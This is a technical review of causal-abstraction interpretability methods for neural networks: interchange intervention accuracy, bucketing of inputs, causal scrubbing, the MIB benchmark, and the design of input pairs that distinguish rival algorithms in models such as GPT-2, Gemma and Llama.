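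To compare a network with randomized ones, the experimenter applies the same method to *B* copies of it with scrambled weights and counts how many reach the real network's score. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by *B* + 1, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none reaches that score. In one demonstration, probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies of BERT at any layer.

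Comparing results with those from a random network is a good check and easy to run. But the paper's three demonstrations all use probes, so we don't yet know how published IIA results would do on this check. The comparison also can't distinguish between two algorithms that both score higher than the random network.

The paper defines an *interpretability task* by three choices: which questions an explanation must answer about the network, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure error. The graded score of Geiger and colleagues already includes a distribution of interventions and a measure of agreement, but it takes the algorithm as given. The paper calls a task identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest average error. If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

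A small example in the paper shows that interchange interventions can reveal parallel copies that deletion misses. Two internal nodes each copy the same binary input, and the output is true if either node is. An experimenter who only deletes nodes will find that either one suffices alone, and so ends up with two minimal circuits and no way to choose between them. But if the input is 0 and the experimenter copies the value 1 into one node from another run, the output becomes true, while the circuit that leaves this node out wrongly predicts false. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the output correctly whichever node is changed.

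Ann and Bob's network has its two sets of variables one after the other instead of side by side, and the usual test doesn't help there. IIA only tests an algorithm on swaps at the sites that the algorithm names. If Ann also had to predict the effect of swapping *r*, she would fail, because copying *r* from (0,0) into a run on (1,0) turns the output false while *p* remains 1. The longer algorithm would pass. Testing explanations on swaps outside their own sites looks more promising than adding input pairs, although in a large network nobody knows in advance which swaps would distinguish the explanations.

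The simplest explanation that passes is often a sensible choice, but there isn't always a single simplest one. Ann's and Bob's algorithms are about equally simple, and the two minimal circuits in the paper's example are mirror images of each other.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask anyone making a causal claim about a network to list the assumptions under which the evidence would single out the claimed mechanism. They checked ten papers, two of them on causal abstraction, and none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Their larger check of 30 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether a paper has such a section. They also record the Alpaca study as having no falsifiability test, which seems harsh because that study compared four algorithms and found that two did badly. Their request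 is reasonable and would take a paragraph or two to meet.

### When a unique explanation matters

One reply is that researchers don't need to identify a single true algorithm. Scientists routinely use several models of the same thing, and on this view an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network. Méloux and colleagues treat this pragmatic reply as a serious option. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts a version of it, but holds that useful explanations still need error bars and comparisons with random networks.

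For some purposes the reply is clearly right. If Ann wants to change the output by overwriting *p*, she can use her algorithm to predict the result every time, and it doesn't matter that Bob's account of *r* and *s* is equally good. Someone who wants a model to answer "Simba" can use either of two separate groups of neurons if both work. XOR is an especially easy case because it has only four inputs, so an explanation that predicts the output for all of them can't fail on a new one.

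A language model will receive new inputs, and explanations that agree on every tested prompt can predict different behavior on untested ones. A user who relies on one of these explanations to predict behavior in an unfamiliar setting risks choosing the wrong one, often without knowing that there are others. The pragmatic reply holds only where someone has tested the predictions.

It also fails when the goal is to remove something or to show that it isn't there. Suppose a regulator has to certify that the XOR network never detects when both of its inputs are true. *s* is 1 in exactly that case, but Ann's algorithm has no such variable and still gets a perfect score, so a regulator who relied on it could wrongly certify the network. Similarly, an engineer who disables one group of neurons may leave another group that can do the same work.

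Méloux and colleagues argue in their poster that non-uniqueness is a problem if people expect an explanation to tell them how the network really works. A realist, who thinks there is one correct algorithm to find, needs evidence that singles it out. Other researchers look for something less than a full algorithm. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) responds to the same ambiguity by looking for structure that independently trained networks share. In single-layer transformers trained on sequences from a known random process, its method recovered the rules of that process. This approach avoids choosing between many implementations, but the shared structure may leave out details of the particular network that somebody has to certify or repair.

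## The case for high-level models that hold on part of the inputs

A high-level model can also be right about a network on some inputs and wrong on others, which an average such as IIA doesn't show. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analyst who gets an IIA of 70% should call the explanation mostly successful or completely misleading. They think the analyst should find out which inputs the explanation fails on and change the hypothesis to fit.

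### Early searches for a faithful subset

This approach goes back to some of the first interchange experiments. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied BERT on 2,678 sentence pairs of the taxi-and-car kind. Their algorithm's only variable was the relation between the two differing words. They chose a site in BERT's third layer and ran about seven million swaps, one for every ordered pair of examples. They then looked for subsets of examples in which every swap gave the predicted output, instead of averaging the results. The four largest they found had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

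Even the largest is under 4% of the data, so it's fair to ask whether luck could produce it. If each pair of examples had an even chance of passing, the expected number of fully consistent subsets of size *k* among *n* examples would be

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

For *n* = 2,678 and *k* = 21 this is about 10⁻¹¹. Geiger and colleagues also report that the expected number of subsets larger than 20 is below 10⁻⁸, so chance is a poor explanation for a subset of 98.

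But a subset can be consistent for a trivial reason. If the base and source have the same word relation, the algorithm predicts that the swap changes nothing. When BERT answers the base correctly, an *inert site*, one whose contents don't affect the output on the tested pairs, would pass every such swap. Half of the examples have each relation, so an inert site could produce a consistent subset of up to 1,339 examples, far larger than any they found. They guarded against this by checking that each subset contained many swaps that changed BERT's output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the search for the largest subset required at least one pair whose swap changed the output, which is a weak requirement when a subset can contain thousands of pairs.

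### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues consider the early searches too rigid, because a single failed swap breaks up a subset. They allow some failures and let different inputs follow different algorithms.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, and it learned to answer all 1,000 possible inputs correctly. They then wrote seven candidate algorithms with one intermediate variable each. The variable is X, Y or Z in the first three, the sum of two of the numbers in the next three, and the total in the last. Suppose the base is 4+2+8 and the source is 3+9+7. In the candidate with X+Y, the interchange replaces the base's 6 with the source's 12, so the candidate predicts 12+8=20.

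DAS found good alignments for the single numbers up to layer 4 of 12, and by layer 11 only the total still fitted. In between, the candidates for X+Y and for Z scored higher than the others, but neither was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues think X+Y did better because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to Z while it processes Y. They interpret the gradual change as a sign that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

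A *combined model* describes this by dividing the inputs into groups and assigning one candidate high-level model to each. In the paper's example, the network adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and adds all three at once when X is greater than 6.

The candidate with the total fits at every layer, but only because it makes no claim about how the network reaches the total. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They define the *strength* of a combined model as the share of inputs assigned to any other candidate:

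$$\text{strength}=1-\frac{\text{inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups. An analyst can always get perfect faithfulness by assigning every input to the trivial model, but the strength is then zero. The aim is to get the most strength for a chosen minimum of faithfulness, and the procedure is:

1. Learn an alignment for each candidate separately, and leave it unchanged from then on.
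2. For each candidate, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Give the pair a weight of 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
3. Sort the inputs by how well they connect to others, and add them to a group one at a time while the average weight stays above the minimum.
4. Assign the largest group to its candidate, remove those inputs, and repeat with what is left.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any of their members alone when the minimum was 0.9 or higher, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At a minimum of 0.8, this advantage disappeared.

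The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". Each has two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places where a "not" may appear, which gives 64 inputs. At layer 10, when perfect faithfulness was required, no single candidate covered more than half of the inputs. Combining the candidate for X with the one for X after its own "not" covered 75%. Combining a variable for whether X has a "not" with one for X after both its own "not" and the outer one covered 88%. When the minimum faithfulness was 0.8, every candidate alone covered all 64 inputs.

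These gains are smaller than they look because the score counts only swaps within a group. If the base and source are in different groups, the source has no value for the variable that the base uses. One candidate that covers 32 of the 64 inputs accounts for 25% of all base-source pairs. Adding a second candidate that covers 16 more inputs raises coverage to 75% of inputs but only 31% of pairs.

An inert site could also produce some of these figures. Half of the 64 inputs have X true, and the candidate for X predicts that swapping X among them changes nothing, so it would cover all 32 with perfect faithfulness. Of the other 32, the 16 where X has a "not" all have the same value after the "not" is applied, so the second candidate would cover those, again bringing the total to 75%.

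The actual sites probably had some effect. Every candidate reached 0.8 on the full set of inputs, while an inert site would score about 0.75 for a variable like X. Two candidates at inert sites also could not cover 88%. The addition results are much less vulnerable to this problem because only 100 of the 1,000 inputs share any one value of X.

### Sorting inputs into buckets

The groups in a combined model are lists of inputs, so they don't determine where a new input belongs. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, a May 2026 paper from a team that again includes Geiger, adds a rule for assigning new inputs to groups and uses the groups to work out what the hypothesis is missing. The procedure has four steps.

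1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap points to the hypothesis and not to an ordinary mistake.
2. Find an alignment with DAS or by swapping whole hidden vectors. A score above chance but well below 1 is the interesting case.
3. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions. Two inputs are *interchange-consistent* if both swaps give the predicted output for every variable, and a graph links all such pairs. Then search the graph for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. That group is the first bucket. The search can repeat on the remaining inputs, and whatever is left at the end forms the last bucket.
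4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input.

Finding the largest clique in a graph, a group in which every pair is linked, is generally too slow. The search instead starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked. The 98% threshold prevents a few failures from splitting a large group.

The classifier can use features that people have labeled, such as the position of a word. It can also use features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If people can state the rule the classifier learns, they also know which inputs the hypothesis applies to.

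### A logic task with a known answer

The researchers first tried this on a task whose correct formula they knew. GPT-2 small reads six tokens and learns to output the truth value of

$$o_5=(o_1 \text{ and } o_2)\text{ or } o_3$$

Here *o*₁ is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, *o*₂ if the first and sixth differ, and *o*₃ if the second and fourth are the same. *o*₄ is true if *o*₁ and *o*₂ are both true.

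They deliberately started with a hypothesis that was too simple, whose only variable was the final answer, *o*₅. DAS found *o*₅ almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, as it should. It also found an alignment at an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

A site that held only *o*₃ would score about that much. After the swap, the network would combine the base's *o*₄ with the source's *o*₃, while the hypothesis predicts the source's *o*₅. If *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ are independent and each is true half the time, *o*₄ is true a quarter of the time, and the agreement is:

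| Source's *o*₃ | Probability | Network's output | Predicted output | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1/2 | true | true | 1 |
| False | 1/2 | base's *o*₄ | source's *o*₄ | (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 5/8 |

The expected score is 1/2 + (1/2 × 5/8) = 13/16, or about 0.81. An inert site would score only about 0.53.

The same assumption predicts the buckets. If *o*₄ is false in both inputs, the network and the hypothesis both give the source's *o*₃, so every swap works. If *o*₄ is true in both, every swap also works, because the answer is true either way. If *o*₄ is true in only one input, both swaps work only when *o*₃ is true in both inputs, which happens a quarter of the time. The largest fully linked group should therefore be the three-quarters of inputs where *o*₄ is false.

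In most of the first bucket's inputs *o*₄ was false, and in most of the other's it was true. Swaps mostly worked within each bucket and mostly failed between them. A classifier that used the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃ and another that used sparse-autoencoder features made largely the same predictions for unseen inputs.

The researchers concluded from this result that the hypothesis needed *o*₄ as a separate variable, so they searched for it. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the prompt in layer 7, and less well at an earlier site in layer 5. When they bucketed the inputs at this earlier site, *o*₁ was false for every input in the first bucket, and they concluded that *o*₄ consists of *o*₁ and *o*₂. Separate alignment searches then located *o*₃ at the first imperfect site and *o*₁ at the second.

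This is the best argument for using failures to revise a hypothesis. Adding *o*₄ to the hypothesis accounted for the failed swaps, but it also implied that some site in the network holds *o*₄, and the search for that site could have failed.

The second round is less convincing. If *o*₁ is false, *o*₄ is false too, so swapping *o*₄ between inputs in that bucket should never change the output, and a site with no effect on the output would pass. The separate search that found *o*₁ at the site is better evidence.

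The researchers say that the procedure recovers the high-level hypothesis from scratch. This slightly overstates the result, because they gave the first classifier the truth values of *o*₁, *o*₂ and *o*₃, so they already knew what to look for. They acknowledge that the method needs a specified task and a candidate alignment to start from, and describe it as a structured program search.

They also conclude that GPT-2 uses the intended formula and not the equivalent "(*o*₁ or *o*₃) and (*o*₂ or *o*₃)". But they report searching only for *o*₁ to *o*₄, not for the two "or" variables of the rival formula. As the XOR example showed, a network can contain the variables of two different formulas at different sites.

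### Who filled the cup, and which language a city speaks

The next experiment used a pretrained language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt lists ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and ends with a question about who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model computes the position of the relevant fact in the list and uses that position to retrieve the name. If the question in the source prompt is about the tenth fact, copying the model's state from the source prompt into the base prompt should make the model answer with the person in the base prompt's tenth fact.

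The researchers swapped the whole hidden vector at the last token in layer 15. The hypothesis worked well near the ends of the list and badly in the middle. An earlier study had found the same pattern by plotting accuracy at each position, and bucketing found the same boundary from the graph alone. Although only 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked, the first bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three facts and the last one.

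If the questions were spread evenly over the ten positions, those four positions would contain 40% of the prompts, but only 16% of the pairs would have both prompts in them. Those pairs would still account for about two-thirds of all the links, so the hypothesis mostly fails elsewhere.

On unseen prompts of the same kind, a classifier using only the position selected a bucket with an IIA of 90%, in which 81% of pairs were linked. The share of linked pairs is lower because a link requires both swaps to work, and 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs linked. The researchers take this to mean that the model's own hidden state distinguishes the two kinds of prompt. The position rule is less accurate, but a person can read it and use it to tell when to trust the explanation.

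In the last experiment, the researchers looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. They used a variant of DAS that trains a subspace so that swapping it should change the model's answer about the language but not its answers about the country, continent, coordinates and time zone. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked.

Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few large language groups but doesn't represent language in general.

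The evidence doesn't support even that much. If the base and source are both English-speaking cities, the hypothesis predicts that the answer stays "English", so swapping a site that has no effect on the answer would match the prediction every time. The same swap would fail whenever the cities have different languages. If the trained subspace had almost no effect, the buckets would therefore be the most common languages in the data. Such a subspace would also meet the second training goal perfectly, because it would never change the other answers.

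### Choosing the inputs after seeing the results

Discarding the inputs where a hypothesis fails raises its score, so selecting inputs by outcome could in principle rescue any hypothesis. Random successes rarely form large groups, so luck is a small danger. A bigger danger is groups where the hypothesis predicts no change in the output, because these can be very large and appear to fit the hypothesis perfectly.

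The table below compares the buckets with the score an inert site would get on the same inputs. The figure for the list task assumes the four positions are equally common.

| Bucket | Reported result within the bucket | IIA of an inert site |
|---|---|---|
| Logic task, *o*₄ false | high IIA | 0.50 |
| Logic task, *o*₄ true | high IIA | 1.00 |
| Logic task, second round, *o*₁ false | high IIA | 1.00 |
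| List task, first three facts and last | 0.90 with the position rule | about 0.25 |
| English-speaking cities | about 0.98 | 1.00 |

The score within a bucket also proves little by itself, because the search accepts only groups with at least 98% of their links. A fair test needs inputs that weren't used to form the bucket. The list task comes closest to this, because once the classifier has learned that the hypothesis holds for positions 1, 2, 3 and 10, new prompts can show whether that rule is wrong.

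A classifier doesn't protect against empty buckets, though. In the city experiment, it assigned unseen inputs to the right bucket 90% of the time. This suggests that the hidden state contains information about the language, which was already clear, but it doesn't show that the trained subspace affects the answer. Scoring only the swaps that should change the output would expose the problem, as would reporting the inert score alongside the real one.

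Pîslar and colleagues could not test new inputs in the same way, because they had already used all 1,000 sums and all 64 logical expressions. Their coverage figures are correct for those inputs, but they chose and scored the groups on the same swaps. They could still have looked for a short rule that describes each group, such as "X is at most 3". Such a rule would be a claim about how the network works, whereas it would be hard to learn anything from an arbitrary list of sums.

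The statistical problem is easier to handle. Asiaee warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic when an analyst tests many candidates and reports the best. One remedy is to divide the allowed error among all the candidates. With buckets, it's simpler to fix the rule first and then draw new pairs from the inputs it selects, which leaves only one score to estimate.

Asiaee also shows how to look for failures without distorting the overall score. An analyst who tests a suspicious kind of swap twice as often as planned gives each of those results half the weight. But in one of his experiments, focusing the tests this way roughly doubled the number needed to confirm a high score, from 64 to 131. The method is more useful to someone revising a hypothesis, who wants to know where it fails.

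Testing a rule on new inputs doesn't show how far it extends. The new prompts in the list task used the same template with ten facts, so the 98% result isn't evidence about a list of thirty facts or an ordinary paragraph.

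## Which input pairs can tell rival algorithms apart

In the city experiment, swaps between English-speaking cities couldn't reveal an inert subspace. Similarly, if two rival algorithms give the same counterfactual label on every tested pair, no result can favor one over the other. An analyst can check for this before running any swaps, because the labels come from the algorithms alone.

### One base and four sources

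In the addition task of Pîslar and colleagues, GPT-2 small adds three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The base is 4+2+8, so without a swap the answer is 14. An analyst thinks a certain site holds X+Y, but it might hold Y+Z, Y alone, X alone, the whole sum, or nothing that matters. The table shows what the network would output in each case after a swap from each of four sources.

| What the site holds | Source (4,9,8) | Source (3,9,7) | Source (1,5,3) | Source (1,9,3) |
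|---|---|---|---|---|
| X+Y | 21 | 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Y+Z | 21 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Y | 21 | 21 | 17 | 21 |
| X | 14 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| X+Y+Z | 21 | 19 | 9 | 13 |
| Nothing relevant | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

The source (4,9,8) changes only Y, as a controlled experiment normally would. Four of the six candidates predict 21, and the other two predict 14. If the network outputs 21, the analyst learns that the site carries Y in some form but can't tell whether it also carries X or Z, and more pairs that change only Y wouldn't help.

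Changing all three numbers isn't enough either. In (3,9,7), X and Z both fall by 1, so X+Y and Y+Z change by the same amount and both hypotheses predict 20. In (1,5,3), X falls by 3 and Y rises by 3, so X+Y stays at 6 and the analyst's hypothesis predicts the same answer as a site that has no effect on the output.

The source (1,9,3) gives a different output for each of the six candidates in the table. It would also separate two candidates missing from the table, since a site with Z alone would give 9 and one with X+Z would give 6. It works because each combination of the three changes (−3, +7 and −5) adds up to a different total. For this base, 382 of the 1,000 possible sources separate all six candidates in the table, so an analyst who draws a few at random and works out the labels will soon find one that does.

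The labels also have to be right. In an appendix, Pîslar and colleagues use the same base with the source (3,9,7) to explain how they generate training data, but they misprint 3+9 as 11. This makes the label for X+Y 19 instead of 20, and 19 happens to be the output of a site that holds the whole sum.

### How far apart two scores can be

A *distinguishing pair* for two high-level models is a base-source pair on which they give different labels. Let *D* be the share of such pairs in the test set, and suppose the analyst scores both models at the same alignment. The network gives one output per swap. Where the labels agree, both models hit or both miss, and on a distinguishing pair at most one of them can hit. It follows that

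$$|\mathrm{IIA}_1-\mathrm{IIA}_2|\le D\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{IIA}_1+\mathrm{IIA}_2\le 2-D$$

If the first model scores 1, the network's output equals that model's label on every pair. The second model then matches the output only on pairs where the two models' labels agree, so it scores 1 − *D*. Two earlier figures follow this rule. In the three-shape equality task, *D* was 4/9 between the left equality and the first object, so the wrong hypothesis scored 0.56. For Alpaca, moving the finished answer and moving the left check agreed on 68% of random pairs, so *D* was 0.32.

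The second inequality is useful for interpreting published results. If two rival algorithms both score 0.95 at the same alignment, *D* is at most 0.10, so at least 90% of the pairs could not distinguish them.

*D* depends on how the analyst samples input pairs. If we draw both the base and the source at random in the addition task, X+Y and Y+Z give the same label only when X and Z change by the same amount, which happens 6.7% of the time. *D* is therefore 0.933. If X+Y scores 1 on these pairs, Y+Z scores 0.067. If every source changes only Y, *D* is 0 for these two algorithms. Random pairs separate these algorithms well because the task has many possible answers. With true-or-false answers, one pair can split the rivals into at most two groups, so separating six candidates takes at least three pairs.

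The bound applies only when both models share an alignment. Most studies learn a separate alignment for each candidate. Two algorithms can then both score 1 at different sites, as Ann's and Bob's did, however large *D* is. A large *D* is still necessary, because if *D* is 0 on the training pairs, the two searches receive identical labels and are the same search.

### What a useless site would score

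The table's rows for an inert site and a whole-state swap are worth including in every comparison, because they represent mistakes that any study can make. An inert site's IIA is the share of pairs whose label equals the base's output. A whole-state swap replaces everything at a layer, so its IIA is the share of pairs whose label equals the source's output. Calculating either figure requires only the labels and the network's outputs without intervention.

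Call the inert site's score *u*. Any IIA is then a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=u\,a+(1-u)\,c$$

Here *a* is the hit rate on pairs where the output should stay the same, and *c* is the hit rate on pairs where it should change. An inert site has *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.

Suppose an analyst tests the X+Y hypothesis on 1,000 pairs, and in 950 of them the source has the same X+Y as the base. A site where the swap has no effect scores 0.95. A site where the swap transfers X+Y correctly half the time, and never changes an answer that should stay the same, scores 0.975. The score can fall below 0.95 only if the swap changes answers that should stay the same. Testing an irrelevant site is therefore almost certain not to refute the hypothesis, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell that this is so. Reporting *a* and *c* separately would solve this without extra work.

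Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, built pairs on which both useless swaps score zero. They studied how language models pick up a task from a few labeled examples in the prompt. They hypothesized that a model first works out the answer and then expresses it in whichever label words the examples use. The source prompt uses the words "true" and "false", and the model answers "true". The base prompt uses "cat" and "dog" for the same two classes and ends with a different question, which the model answers with "dog". Tao, Chen and Liu then copied the last token's hidden state from the source to the base.

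If the copied state has no effect, the model still outputs "dog". If the state contains the finished answer, the model outputs "true". The model should output "cat" only if the state contains an answer that the model hasn't yet converted into words.

All three outcomes appeared in Gemma-7B, at different depths. The output was mostly "dog" for swaps in layers 1 to 17. In layers 18 to 20, the model gave the predicted word at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of label words, and from layer 21 "true" gradually replaced it. Recording the output word is much more informative than recording only the hit rate, because a miss also shows what the site held instead.

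In this design, every label differs from the base's answer and there are only two classes, so a swap that flipped every answer would score 1. Adding an equal number of pairs where the answer should stay the same would reduce that score to 0.5.

### Sources that should change nothing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses only pairs of this second kind. A hypothesis about a site implies that some inputs are interchangeable there. If the site holds only X+Y, the analyst can overwrite its contents with those from any other input with the same X+Y, and the network should behave as before. Causal scrubbing samples such replacements at random and checks whether the behavior stays the same. It never changes the value of a variable in the algorithm, so there is no new output to predict, and the analyst uses the algorithm only to determine which sources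 are allowed.

The allowed source (1,5,3) has the same X+Y as the base (4,2,8), so if a site carries X+Y, the interchange should leave the answer at 14. The answer would change to 12 if the site carried Y+Z, 17 if it carried Y, 11 if it carried X, and 9 if it carried the whole sum, so an answer of 14 rules out all four. A source that keeps the variable fixed is therefore good at exposing a site that carries something else. It can't expose an inert site, which would also leave the answer at 14, but a source that changes X+Y would.

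The full procedure can also detect an inert site, because it replaces whatever is irrelevant under the hypothesis. Suppose the analyst claims that one site holds X+Y, a second holds Z, and nothing else in the layer matters. The first site can then take its contents from (1,5,3), the second from (9,7,8), and the rest of the layer from an unrelated input such as (10,10,1). The predicted output is still 6+8=14. If the first site is inert and the network stores X+Y elsewhere in the layer, the stored sum will be 20 and the network will output 28.

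The two approaches miss different things:

| Mistake | Source changes the variable | Source keeps the variable |
|---|---|---|
| The site does nothing | Caught | Missed, unless the rest of the layer is replaced too |
| The site holds a different quantity | Caught if the labels differ | Caught if that quantity changes and affects the output |
| The hypothesis says the site holds the entire input, but it holds only X+Y | Caught | Missed |

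Causal scrubbing misses the mistake in the last row because no other input has the same X, Y and Z, so the hypothesis allows no replacements and always passes. A swap from (1,9,3) reveals the mistake, since a site with the entire input would give 13 and one with X+Y would give 18. Causal scrubbing also compares average behavior over a dataset instead of checking each swap, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

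Redwood Research used the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on a network that checks whether parentheses balance. An analyst can use both kinds of source on the same hypothesis and, judging by the table, probably should.

### The pairs in a public benchmark

The *MIB* benchmark mixes the two kinds in most of its tasks. Mueller and colleagues fix the sources for each base in advance to test every method on the same pairs. They argue that the source largely defines the task. For example, with the base "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a source that replaces a name with a random one tests only whether the model prefers the right name to a random one.

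The multiple-choice task in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* has the clearest design. The hypothesis is that a model finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter printed there. In one example, the base has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, so the answer is C. The source has options labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct, so the answer is D. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model answer A, the fourth letter in the base, while copying the finished letter should make it answer D.

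Mueller and colleagues use sources that change the position of the right answer, the letters, or both:

| What differs in the source | Prediction if the site holds the position | Prediction if the site holds the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | The source's answer | The source's answer |
| Letters only | The base's answer | The source's answer |
| Both | The base's letter at the source's position | The source's answer |

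Sources that change only the position can't distinguish a site that carries the position from one that carries the letter, and sources that change only the letters can't distinguish it from an inert site. Only sources that change both can distinguish all three. If the three kinds of source count equally, an inert site and a site that carries only the letter will each score about one-third on the position hypothesis.

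In the published results, swapping the full hidden vector gave an average IIA for the position of 44% across layers in Gemma-2 2B and 46% in Llama-3.1 8B, not far above one-third. In the best layer it reached 77% and 68%, compared with 93% and 91% for DAS. In the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, the full vector already reached 99% in its best layer. The model apparently carries the position without the letter there, so a learned subspace had almost nothing left to separate.

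For questions about cities, the benchmark balances the base prompts instead: half ask about the attribute that the swap targets, and half ask about another attribute. Copying a city's country should change the answer to "which country?" but not the answer to "which language?". Swapping a site that has no effect on the output gets only the questions about other attributes right. Swapping the full hidden vector at the city's name should carry over all of the source city's attributes, so it gets only the questions about the targeted attribute right. Each therefore scores about one-half, or a little more when two cities share an answer. In the best layers, the full vector scored 53–62% on this test and DAS scored 64–85%. This test would have revealed the useless subspace suspected in the earlier city experiment.

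In addition, a tightly controlled input pair can fail to distinguish the carry from the finished sum. With 17+75 as the base and 11+71 as the source, only the carry changes among the quantities that determine the answer, so copying it should turn 92 into 82. Mueller and colleagues want such pairs because they reduce unintended side effects. But 82 is also the source's own answer, so a site that holds the finished sum would pass too. The other half of the pairs are random, and a site that holds the finished sum usually fails on those. If the controlled pairs all follow this example, a site that has no effect on the output scores about 25% overall, and one that holds the finished sum scores about 50%.

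### Three ways to look up an item in a list

New pairs can also overturn a conclusion that older pairs supported. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to link each person to a food and retrieve the right person. Several studies concluded that models do this by position, which was also the hypothesis in the cup experiment. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, suspected that the settings tested were too narrow. The best evidence came from lists of only two or three clauses, with questions about the last item in a clause.

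The paper describes two alternatives. In the *lexical* mechanism, the model keeps the word in the question and looks for the clause that contains it. In the *reflexive* mechanism, the model has already found the answer and keeps a pointer to that word. If the source repeats the base's list and only asks about another person, all three mechanisms predict the same answer. The paper therefore uses pairs that arrange the same words differently.

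| Clause | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copy the hidden state of the last token from the source to the base. If that state holds a position, the model should fetch the food in the base's second clause and answer "jam". If it holds the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

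Each of these four predictions is a food in the base's list, so the list needs at least four clauses for all four predictions to differ. The older experiments with two or three clauses couldn't have run this test.

With lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Those that matched none of the three predictions tended to fall near the predicted position, which suggests that the model represents position only roughly. The same overall pattern appeared in nine models from three families, and it fits the result of the cup experiment.

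These pairs still can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer, because the reflexive prediction, "pie", is also the source's own answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point this out and use a separate experiment to resolve it. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms matched the language model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

### When every pair in a task is useless

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had two rival algorithms that no input pair from the original task could tell apart. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model represents the months in a circle, so it might count six steps around the circle to reach February. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6+8=14, and then convert 14 to February.

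The two hypotheses differ on whether the relevant site holds a month or an ordinary sum after the model has combined its inputs. Two months after January gives a sum of 3, and seven months after August gives a sum of 15, but both answers are March. If we copy the site from either question into another months question, both hypotheses predict March. Their predictions agree for every source, so *D* is 0 over the whole task. DAS found a subspace for the output month with an IIA of 100% just after layer 18, but this score supports both hypotheses equally.

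Feucht and colleagues told the two algorithms apart by changing the base prompt's task. They copied the state from a months question into a plain addition prompt, where the model can answer with any number. If the site holds only the month, sources with sums of 3 and 15 must have the same effect. If it holds the sum, the model should output 3 for one and 15 for the other. Llama's answers differed, and they matched the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit because it never needs it for months.

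By itself, this swap shows only that a months question produces the sum in a form that later layers can use for addition. The model might still ignore the sum when it answers about months, so the researchers also ran the swap in reverse. Copying the state from "6+8=" into a months question should make the model answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly on its own. In the same test for weekdays and hours, the swap worked at least 40% of the time at the best layer. Together, the two directions are strong evidence that Llama adds first and converts afterwards, although a success rate of 40% means something else could also contribute.

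### Letting an algorithm choose the next pair

In each of these studies, somebody had to notice a particular confusion and invent pairs to remove it. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, automate the choice. Two models are *observationally equivalent* if they fit all the ordinary data equally well, even though they may disagree once someone intervenes. Their procedure is:

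1. Collect every candidate that fits the ordinary data.
2. Find an intervention on which at least two of the remaining candidates disagree, normally the cheapest one.
3. Carry it out on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention within a fixed cost limit separates any of the survivors.

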